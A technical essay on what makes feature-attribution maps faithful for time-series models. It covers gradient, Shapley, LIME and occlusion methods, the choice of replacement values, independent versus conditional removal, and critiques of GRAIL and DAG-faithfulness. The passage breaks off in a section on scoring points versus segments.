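# What Makes an Attribution Faithful for Time Series, and Why Few Methods Are Built for Temporal Data

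## What an attribution says about a time-series model

An attribution method takes one prediction from a trained model and scores each part of the input for how much it contributed to that prediction. The scores form a heat map over the pixels of a photograph, or over the moments and variables of a time series, which is a set of measurements in time order. Time series are common in medicine, finance and industry, and the models that perform best on them are often deep neural networks, which nobody can understand by inspection. Most of the tools for explaining these models were first developed in other fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) surveyed after-the-fact explanations of convolutional networks on time series, and every method it covered had started in computer vision.

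### The series, the output and the map

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is an example of a multivariate time series, which records several variables, or *channels*, in parallel. The channels of an ECG are called leads, and each lead records the heart's electrical activity from a different position. A series $x$ has $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, and $x_{t,d}$ is the reading at time $t$ in channel $d$. Ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG at 500 readings per second has $T = 5000$ and $D = 12$, or 60,000 numbers.

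A model $f$ turns the series into an output. For a classifier, let $f(x)$ be its score for one class, such as right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. An *attribution map* is a table $\phi$ of the same shape as the series. Each score $\phi_{t,d}$ measures how much the reading at time step $t$ in channel $d$ contributed to this one prediction. In most methods, a positive score means the reading is evidence for the class, and a negative score means it is evidence against it.

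A contribution needs a comparison. Many methods compare $x$ with a second input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, and divide up the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{t,d} \phi_{t,d} = f(x) - f(x')$$

The entries of $x'$ are *replacement values*, which a method substitutes for inputs it treats as absent. Most papers call them the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for object recognition. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives all zeros or the average input as the usual choice for time series, but a flat line on an ECG still carries information.

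### The general-purpose methods

The oldest and cheapest method is gradient saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. The score is the slope of the output with respect to each reading, usually without its sign:

$$\phi_{t,d} = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right|$$

The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a reading, which can differ greatly from the reading's actual effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the reading's attribution is zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

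Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along a straight path from the replacement input to the real one:

$$\phi_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the reading a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

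Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how much the output changes, without using slopes, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did with portions of an image. If $S$ is a set of readings and $x \setminus S$ is the series with those readings altered, the score of $S$ is $f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that for time series, $S$ is typically a window of consecutive steps.

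Removing one part at a time has a blind spot. Suppose an ECG contains two abnormal beats and the model raises its score from 0 to 1 if it finds at least one. Taking out either beat alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be added. For an input $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ inputs,

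$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Whichever abnormal beat comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. The price is the number of subsets, which doubles with every input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, far below 60,000. Software therefore samples the subsets or scores inputs in groups.

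*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method of this family. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the readings in $S$. This expectation is hard to compute, so the common approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which they almost never are in a time series.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple one. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the complicated model's output on each, and fits the simple model to those outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that one weighting of the copies makes this regression return Shapley values.

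Layer-wise relevance propagation works from inside the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output $f(x)$ and pass it backwards layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In their basic rule a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends to each unit $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ had sent up:

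$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. Bach and colleagues point out that different rules for dividing the total can all keep it constant but give different results.

All of these methods return a table of numbers that leaves out much of how the model behaves. For example, three models could use the two abnormal beats from the earlier example differently. The first outputs 1 if at least one beat is present, the second outputs 1 only if both are, and the third adds ½ for each. Shapley values are ½ and ½ for all three models. Occlusion distinguishes them, giving 0 and 0 for the first, 1 and 1 for the second, and ½ and ½ for the third, but its scores for the first two don't add up to the output. None of these scores is a mistake, but Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution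 method makes assumptions, and that a map can be interpreted only alongside the comparison that produced it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

An explanation can be good in several ways, which the literature often conflates. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its distinctions also apply to time-series models. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attribution map mostly means how well it matches what they expected to see. A third quality, *readability*, is how easily a person can take the explanation in.

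A map can have any of these without the others. Suppose an ECG classifier has learned to recognise one hospital's recording machine by a faint hum, because most of the sick patients come from that hospital. A faithful map gives high scores to the hum. A cardiologist will find this map implausible, which is a useful warning that the model relies on the hum. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the second, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

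An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the predictions that came with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

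Inspecting attributions by eye is even less reliable for time series. Rojat and colleagues observe that people understand a photograph or a sentence at once but are not used to reading a signal as a curve. ECGs are a partial exception because cardiologists know what their patterns mean. This makes ECGs a good domain for judging whether an attribution map is plausible, but it also makes a plausible map especially likely to be mistaken for a faithful one.

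Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than as all or nothing. Their reasoning is that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and that anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. Judging by degree seems right for time series too, since a method may work well for a classifier that reacts to single spikes and poorly for one that reacts to rhythm.

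### What is different about temporal data

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) criticize popular attribution methods for treating time points as independent and ignoring how they follow from one another. This criticism covers several properties of temporal data, which do not all affect faithfulness in the same way.

Values in a time series often depend on values at other times, which is called *autocorrelation*. An ECG reading, for example, is usually close to the one two milliseconds earlier. This dependence affects whether an attribution is faithful, as an example from *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows. A model receives two readings but uses only the second, which equals $\delta$ times the first plus noise. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.8, both readings are 1 where their average is 0, and the model's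 output is the second reading itself. If $v(S)$ treats the readings as independent, Shapley values give the first reading 0 and the second 1. If $v(S)$ is the true conditional expectation, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, because knowing the first reading already raises the expected output to 0.8. The conditional scores correctly reflect what the first reading reveals, but the independent scores are more faithful to the model, which never uses that reading. However, computing the independent scores requires feeding the model pairs of readings that the heart would seldom produce.

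The evidence in a time series often lies in a short stretch of readings. An abnormal heartbeat, for example, takes up dozens of consecutive readings, none of which means much alone. If the model responds to the shape of the whole beat, scoring the beat as one unit may be more faithful than scoring each reading separately. If it responds to one sharp peak, scoring the whole beat makes the attribution easier to read but no more faithful.

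The order of values matters in a time series. Shuffling the readings of an ECG, for example, keeps every value but destroys the recording. A model may also raise its score only some time after the event that caused the increase, for instance when an early beat matters because of the long pause that follows. An attribution map that credits only the pause is unfaithful because it leaves out the beat, which the model also used.

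An attribution map can identify the right time but the wrong channel. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) use the example of right bundle branch block, whose characteristic patterns appear in ECG leads V1 and V6. All the leads record the same heart, so their readings are correlated, and a reading in one channel can also depend on readings in another at a different time. Faithfulness concerns the model's behavior, so it includes whether the map shows which lead the model relied on.

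Some evidence is not located at any single time step. Peter and colleagues discuss recordings of a spoken digit, where the task is to tell male from female speakers. The difference lies largely in the pitch of the voice, which no single reading contains. It becomes visible after a Fourier transform, which splits the series into sine waves of fixed rate, called its *frequency components*. A map over time steps might divide the output correctly among thousands of readings without showing that the model had used pitch. Frequency therefore raises a problem of both faithfulness and readability, because the scores may be accurate but are assigned to time steps rather than frequency components.

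The last property, *continuity*, describes the attribution map rather than the data. It is how little the map changes from one time step to the next. A smooth series does not imply a smooth map, since a model may respond only to the peak of a smooth curve. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026), which explains forecasts, treats smoothness as a sign that a map is readable and measures faithfulness separately. Separating the two is safer because, without evidence about the particular model, continuity makes a map easier to read but does not show what the model used.

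### Classification, running prediction and forecasting

The timing of a model's output also affects what an attribution map has to explain. A classifier produces one output for the whole series. It has processed the full recording by then, so a reading near the end can change the significance of one near the start, and a single $T \times D$ map covers the prediction.

In running prediction, the model issues a new output at every step, as a bedside monitor does when it updates a patient's risk each minute. The output at minute $t$ can depend only on readings up to $t$, so each output needs its own set of scores for those readings. One channel read every minute for an hour already requires 1,830 scores. An attribution can explain either why the risk is high or why it has just risen. FIT, a method for this setting, explains the change. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods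 for Global Time Series Explanations* describes FIT as scoring an observation by its contribution to the shift in the model's predicted distribution over time. If a patient's risk has been high and steady for hours, there may be little shift to explain, but a doctor may still want to know what is keeping it high.

In forecasting, the output is itself a series, with $W$ future steps for each of $D$ channels, and every forecast value could have its own $T \times D$ map. A positive score means that a reading raised a predicted value, whereas in classification it counts as evidence for a class. Li and colleagues summarise a forecast in a table of lags by horizons, where a lag is how far back an input lies and a horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. With 128 lags and 72 horizons, the table has 9,216 entries. Averaging over the horizons would make it much smaller, but near and distant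 forecasts depend on different past values. A forecast of electricity demand may depend on the last hour to predict the next one and on yesterday evening to predict this evening. An averaged map would give weight to both inputs without showing which forecast depended on which.

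## Choosing what replaces a removed value

Many attribution methods have to treat part of a series as absent, but a trained network usually cannot accept a gap. If it requires 5,000 readings per lead, any removed readings must be replaced with other values. A *removal rule* is the full procedure for treating part of a series as absent, including how it draws the replacement values. The same method can produce different maps of the same prediction simply because the removal rules differ.

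### Why a series has no "off" value

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stretch of an ECG has no standard "off" state. A flat line is a poor replacement because a monitor records one when the heart has stopped, so a classifier may treat it as strong evidence of illness.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems in forecasting electricity demand. Forecasters often standardize an input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A replacement value of zero then means average demand, and the map explains only how the forecast differs from the one for an average week. If the replacement value for the input that marks holidays is "not a holiday", that input scores zero on every ordinary day. The day of the week is even harder to replace, because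 every weekday is equally common and a constant replacement, such as seven Mondays in a row, never occurs.

Integrated gradients multiplies each averaged slope by $x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}$, the difference between a reading and its replacement value. A reading that equals its replacement value therefore scores zero, however strongly the model depends on it.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows how much the choice of replacement value can change an attribution map. It explains a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solution circles two lobes in turn. When the replacement was the system's mean state, integrated gradients treated the two lobes roughly alike. When it was a state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. The study concludes that "only the question differs",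 since the network and the method were the same both times.

Zero occasionally has a physical meaning. The model in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses air pressure readings from an airfoil to detect damage. A pressure coefficient of zero means no aerodynamic load, so replacing removed values with zero gives a map that explains the difference between this airfoil and one in still air. The study also uses each channel's mean as a replacement, which keeps the average pressure, so the map can credit only the fluctuations around it. The mean is a sensible choice when damage shows in the vibration, but not when it shows in the average pressure.

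### The common replacements

Suppose a method removes one heartbeat from an ECG. Each kind of replacement puts something different in its place.

| Replacement | What appears in place of the beat | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A flat line at zero | The model may treat the flat line as evidence |
| Channel mean | A flat line at the average level | The average level gets no credit |
| Random noise | A rough, patternless stretch | The model may respond to the roughness |
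| Blurring | A lower, wider beat | Slow changes survive and get no credit |
| Part of another recording | A real beat in the wrong context | It may not fit what surrounds it |
| Draw from a learned conditional generator | A beat that suits the rest of the recording | The removed information may come back |

A realistic replacement can matter a great deal. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) used attribution scores to select channels for training further classifiers. They replaced removed values with either zeros or a prototype, which averages the training series within each class and then averages the classes. On synthetic data with 20 informative channels out of 40, occlusion found 19 of the 20 with the prototype but only 4 with zeros. Sampled Shapley values found 9 with the prototype and 2 with zeros. None of the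 four combinations selected an uninformative channel.

On four real multichannel datasets, the prototype had no consistent advantage. With Shapley values it raised the mean accuracy of the retrained classifiers from 0.666 to 0.692, but with occlusion it lowered the mean from 0.689 to 0.665. Accuracy after retraining is also an indirect test, because it shows which channels are useful to new classifiers, not which ones the explained classifier used.

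Replacing whole stretches with real data avoids some artificial shapes. Hertel and colleagues tried filling a missing day of electricity demand with 24 consecutive hours from the training data. The inserted day is smooth in itself, but it may not match the surrounding days or the weather.

### Independent and conditional replacement

*Independent replacement* draws the missing readings without regard to the ones that remain. *Conditional replacement* draws them from their distribution given the remaining readings. Much of the literature calls the first interventional (or marginal) and the second observational. A series is *on-manifold* if it resembles those that the data-generating process could produce and *off-manifold* if it does not. Because time series are autocorrelated, independent replacement easily produces off-manifold series. In the demand forecasts of Hertel and colleagues, it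 can put Friday noon straight after Monday midnight, or a temperature of 30°C in winter.

Suppose two neighbouring readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Their difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.99)} \approx 0.14$. Redrawing one of them independently raises this to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, ten times as much. A model sensitive to sharp peaks may respond to this artificial jump, and the map would then attribute the jump's effect to the removed reading.

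Conditional replacement has the opposite weakness. Once its neighbour is known, a reading has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1-0.99^2} \approx 0.14$, so conditional replacement puts back almost the same value. If the method removes one reading at a time, the output hardly changes, and the reading scores close to zero even if the model relies on it.

For Shapley values, the two-reading example from earlier shows where the rules diverge. In symbols, $X_2 = 0.8X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, and the model is $f_1 = X_2$. With both readings at 1 and their averages at 0, the expected output $v$ for each set of known readings is:

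| Known readings | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| $X_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

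Independent replacement gives $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$. Conditional replacement gives $\tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4$ and leaves 0.6 for $X_2$.

Independent replacement runs into trouble when the dependence is exact. Let $X_2 = 0.8X_1$ with no noise, and compare $f_1$ with

$$f_3 = X_2 + (X_2 - 0.8X_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every series the process can produce, so $f_3$ and $f_1$ give the same output on all real data. Off the manifold they differ. At $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0.8$, the results for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are:

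| | $f_1$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradients | 0 and 1 | −0.8 and 2 |
| Shapley values, independent replacement | 0 and 0.8 | −0.8 and 1.6 |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Integrated gradients with a replacement value of zero gives the same scores here as independent Shapley values. Every point on its path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) is realistic, but the maps still differ because a slope measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays fixed, which never happens in the data.

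### DAG-faithfulness

These models come from *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, which proposes a new standard for explanations of forecasting models. The paper represents a model as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast only if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation can also be turned into a graph by keeping only the inputs whose average scores exceed a threshold. The explanation is *DAG-faithful* if its graph encodes the same conditional independences as the model's graph.

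The paper reduces this standard to two conditions:

- **On-manifold evaluation.** Scores depend only on how the model behaves on data that can occur. Two models that agree on all such data must get the same scores.
- **Conditional separation.** An input scores zero if, given the remaining inputs, it is independent of the output.

The experiments add a model $f_2 = \beta X_2 + \gamma X_1$, which does use $X_1$. The correct score for $X_1$ is therefore zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, and above zero under $f_2$. The paper tests three groups of methods. The first consists of KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression estimate of Shapley values, and three methods that adapt SHAP or LIME to time series. The second uses gradients. The third replaces removed readings with draws from a learned conditional generator (FIT and WinIT) or with a blurred copy of the series (Dynamask).

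| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
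| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All the SHAP, LIME and gradient methods give $X_1$ a nonzero score under $f_3$, which violates on-manifold evaluation. FIT and WinIT avoid that error but miss the true edge in $f_2$, so they do exactly as well as a method that returns zero for every input.

Conditional replacement can detect this edge. The gradient scores are consistent with experiments in which $\gamma$ is 0.5, $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution, and $X_2$ is half of $X_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, redrawing $X_1$ correctly given $X_2$ would change the output of $f_2$ by about 0.5 on average. The zeros must then have another cause, such as a poor generator or the way the two methods turn a change in output into a score.

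Dynamask is the only method that passes all three tests, but only narrowly. Because the threshold is zero, its score of 0.01 under $f_2$ counts as a detection, while the same score from TS-MULE under $f_1$ counts as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.02 would reverse both results.

The theory has larger problems. The paper's main theorem states that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. According to its proof, which uses the same set-up as $f_1$, both the independent and conditional variants give $X_1$ a nonzero score. The conditional variant does, with a score of 0.4 in the worked example, but the independent variant gives zero, as the paper's own KernelSHAP result confirms. The appendix repeats the mistake. It calculates that knowing $X_1$ alone shifts the expected output by a positive amount, then treats SHAP's score as at least some positive multiple of that amount.

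The function $f_3$ could serve as the counterexample for independent replacement, since the theorem requires only that some failure exist. But $f_3$ requires exact dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the paper's definition of an edge breaks down in that case. $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_2$ is known, and $X_2$ is fixed once $X_1$ is known, so the definition gives neither reading an edge even though the output varies. No method could then satisfy conditional separation and also have its scores add up to the output of 0.8.

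ECGs contain this kind of dependence. Six of the twelve standard leads are combinations of signals from the same three limb electrodes, so any two of the six determine the other four, apart from rounding. Conditional separation would give all six a score of zero even if the classifier used only those leads.

Adding even a little noise changes which scores count as correct. If $X_2 = 0.8X_1 + \varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise, however small, then $f_3$ equals $X_2 + \varepsilon$. It differs from $f_1$ only by the noise, but $X_1$ now counts as a true input of $f_3$, and the nonzero scores from KernelSHAP and the gradient methods become correct. This standard is hard to apply to real recordings because the result can depend on noise too small to measure.

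The warning that a map can depend on model behavior no real recording would reveal is still valuable. The examples also show a conflict between the two conditions. Conditional Shapley values satisfy on-manifold evaluation, since $f_1$ and $f_3$ get the same scores, but they fail conditional separation because they credit $X_1$ under $f_1$. Independent Shapley values score $f_1$ correctly but fail on-manifold evaluation.

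### True to the model or true to the data

This conflict predates its application to time series. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. Observing an input's value gives information about the other inputs, while setting it by hand does not. They hold that dropping an input should be treated like setting its value. On this view, SHAP's usual approximation, which treats the inputs as independent, is the right quantity, and the attempts to "improve" it are flawed.

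*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against independent replacement because it splices data points together and evaluates the model on highly unrealistic inputs, which would make sense only if the inputs were independent. Sarpong and Commey report a related objection, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, that strongly correlated inputs can get implausibly large scores. For example, if the bracket in $f_3$ has a weight of 10, the model becomes $X_2 + 10(X_2 - 0.8X_1)$. Its output at $X_1 = 1$ is still 0.8, but the independent Shapley values are −8 for $X_1$ and 8.8 for $X_2$.

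Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and input means $\mu_i$, independent Shapley values have a simple form:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input with a coefficient of zero in a linear model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it is correlated with the other inputs. That would mislead someone debugging the model, but it could help someone checking whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

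Their example of being true to the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, set the top ones to their averages in turn, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with independent replacement. For a linear model this result is nearly guaranteed, because the formula above gives exactly the change in output when an input is set to its average. Still, an applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which inputs affect the model's prediction.

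The test of being true to the data used simulated patient responses to a drug, with 40 causal genes among 1,000. The model was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the causal genes than independent replacement did, because they spread credit across each group. However, independent replacement achieved similar results with a different linear model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional estimates took six hours.

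Faithfulness concerns what the model used, which favours independent replacement. A hospital that wants to know whether its monitor depends on one faulty sensor should use independent replacement, since the fault would break the usual relation between channels. Conditional replacement is better for a researcher who asks which part of a heartbeat reveals a disease, because that question is about the data. Both methods have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that conditional methods require another model of how the inputs are related, while independent methods run the original model on inputs outside its training distribution.

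Hertel and colleagues claim to avoid the dilemma with SHAPformer, a forecasting model that can run with inputs missing. Its attention mechanism gives each input a weight and sets the weights of missing inputs to zero. During training, it hides each day of past demand and each other group of inputs half the time, so that it learns to forecast without them. On real demand data, its typical error was 266 MW, against 263 MW for a comparable ordinary model, and one explanation took 0.6 seconds instead of 484.

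This removes the need for replacement values. However, the test of whether SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data checked only the data, by comparing its scores with the Shapley values of the process that generated a synthetic dataset. A model trained this way learns to predict from $X_1$ when $X_2$ is hidden, so $X_1$ will receive credit even if the model ignores it whenever both are present. The approach also works only for models built for it, so an existing monitor would need retraining.

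### How good a generator has to be

Conditional replacement for an existing model requires a generator that has learned how the parts of a series depend on one another. In one design, from *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), a network takes the original series and a mask that marks which readings to keep, and generates a smooth, realistic series from them. The method pushes the output to match the data distribution, penalises differences from a reference series whose removed readings are replaced with values drawn from the dataset, and checks that the classifier gives its original prediction. Because this last requirement rewards the generator for reproducing the prediction, the generator could restore evidence that the method had removed, although the penalty should limit this.

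In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) measured how much the generator's quality matters. They created synthetic movement data with known distributions, which let them calculate nearly exact Shapley values for both independent and conditional replacement. They defined error as one minus the correlation between the estimated and correct scores.

The two kinds of replacement need separate targets because a map can match one set of scores and still differ from the other. The synthetic data averages zero, so filling with zeros estimates the independent scores exactly, with an error of 0.00 on the simplest dataset. The same map has an error of 0.25 against the conditional scores because they measure a different quantity.

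They also compared two learned generators on three datasets without a repeating rhythm, scoring whole windows of time. The variational autoencoder had errors of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.10, while the flow-matching model had errors of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.29. A learned generator therefore does not guarantee accurate conditional scores. Papillon and colleagues advise checking that a generator can reconstruct a hidden part of the series and using independent replacement if it cannot.

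The autoencoder did better than draws from the true conditional distribution, whose errors were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, probably because of how the benchmark computes scores. It averages five draws, runs the model once on that average, and compares the result with scores based on the exact conditional mean. A generator that always produces something near the mean would do well, even if real series vary much more. An average of realistic series may also be unrealistic, as when heartbeats that arrive at slightly different moments average to a low, wide bump.

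Real data has no correct attribution scores to compare with, and the tests commonly used instead disagree. On ECG windows, replacing removed values with draws from other recordings did slightly better than using the autoencoder on one faithfulness test, 0.91 to 0.85. On another, the autoencoder did better, 0.59 to 0.18.

### GRAIL and its two removal rules

Menadjiev and colleagues designed GRAIL (October 2026) around the removal rule. GRAIL first divides a heartbeat into regions that cardiologists recognise, such as the P wave, the QRS complex (the sharp central spike) and the T wave. It describes each region with a few features, including its level, trend and peak. To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value from a reference group, by default normal beats. A Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves) then regenerates the region to fit those features and join the readings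 on either side.

GRAIL averages the model's output over such draws and divides the credit using Owen values, which are Shapley values that consider only the orders in which a region's features enter consecutively. A region's feature scores therefore add up to the Shapley value the region would get as a single unit. The calculation took about 18 seconds per heartbeat.

For a classifier of premature ventricular contractions, a type of early heartbeat, the QRS complex had the highest average attribution score across 40 abnormal beats and ranked first on 31 of them. This shows that the attribution map matches what cardiologists expect, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, although Menadjiev and colleagues regard it as proof of faithfulness.

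Their main comparison is more informative because it grades every method under two removal rules. One regenerates a region with GRAIL's generator, and the other splices in off-manifold content. The grade is the rank correlation between a region's score and the change in output when the rule removes that region. The results for GRAIL and three of the twelve methods it competed with were:

| Method | Synthetic, regenerated | Synthetic, spliced | ECG, regenerated | ECG, spliced | Engine sensor, regenerated | Engine sensor, spliced |
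|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| WindowSHAP (dynamic) | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 | −0.019 | 0.406 |

On synthetic data, GRAIL drops from first place to last, and the scores of all twelve competitors go from negative to positive. Each method does well when the grading removes content much as the method does. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" when splicing favours their competitors, but regeneration favours GRAIL for the same reason.

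The reversal is much weaker on ECGs, where every method has a positive grade under both rules. GRAIL still drops from first place to behind eight of its twelve competitors, so the paper's claim that it ranks first on real data under both rules is wrong. On the engine-sensor recordings, which are also real data, GRAIL again falls from first place to last, so the strength of the reversal doesn't depend only on whether the data are synthetic or real.

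It is also unclear how far GRAIL's regenerated series are on-manifold. The generator matches each region to the readings at its edges but does not account for the features of other regions. An abnormal QRS complex could therefore end up beside a T wave typical of healthy beats, although in a real heart an abnormal QRS complex often alters the T wave. Menadjiev and colleagues tried a version that draws absent features conditionally, and the region scores were identical to about fifteen decimal places. This version conditions only on features within the same region, and when GRAIL scores whole regions, an absent region has no remaining features to condition on.

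Changing the generator also changes the scores. In a separate run on synthetic data, the Gaussian process scored 0.662 under regeneration and −0.092 under splicing, a variational autoencoder scored 0.610 and 0.335, and a diffusion model scored 0.430 and 0.439. The diffusion model ran on a smaller computing budget.

Menadjiev and colleagues tested the generator directly. If its uncertainty were well calibrated, a tenth of the real readings would fall in each tenth of its predicted distribution. The largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative distributions, which would be close to zero for a calibrated generator, was 0.23 for ECGs with annotated regions and 0.39 for synthetic data. The generator also reproduced the synthetic series less accurately, because their background is unrelated noise, which a Gaussian process that draws smooth curves models poorly. GRAIL's grade of 0.872 therefore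 comes from the data on which its replacements are least realistic, so a high grade under regeneration is weak evidence that the regenerated series could really occur.

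## Choosing between points, windows and shapes

A removal rule specifies what replaces the removed readings, but not how many to remove at once. An attribution method can score each reading separately or score a *segment*, a run of consecutive time steps, as one unit. The choice matters most when the evidence lies in a run of readings and no single reading is informative alone.

### One detector, several maps

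Suppose a detector reads five adjacent samples and outputs 1 if at least three exceed a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the input we want to explain, all five exceed it. Removing a sample means replacing it with a value below the threshold.

Removing any single sample leaves four high ones, so the output stays at 1 and occlusion gives every sample a score of zero. The gradients are also zero, because a small enough change in any sample has no effect. Yet removing any three samples flips the output to 0. Shapley values, by contrast, give each sample 1/5, because when samples are added in random order, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the third, and each sample is equally likely to be third.

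Grouping the samples into blocks gives other answers:

| Units | Occlusion scores | Shapley values | Shapley credit per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single samples | 0 each | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| One block of five | 1 | 1 | 1/5 each |
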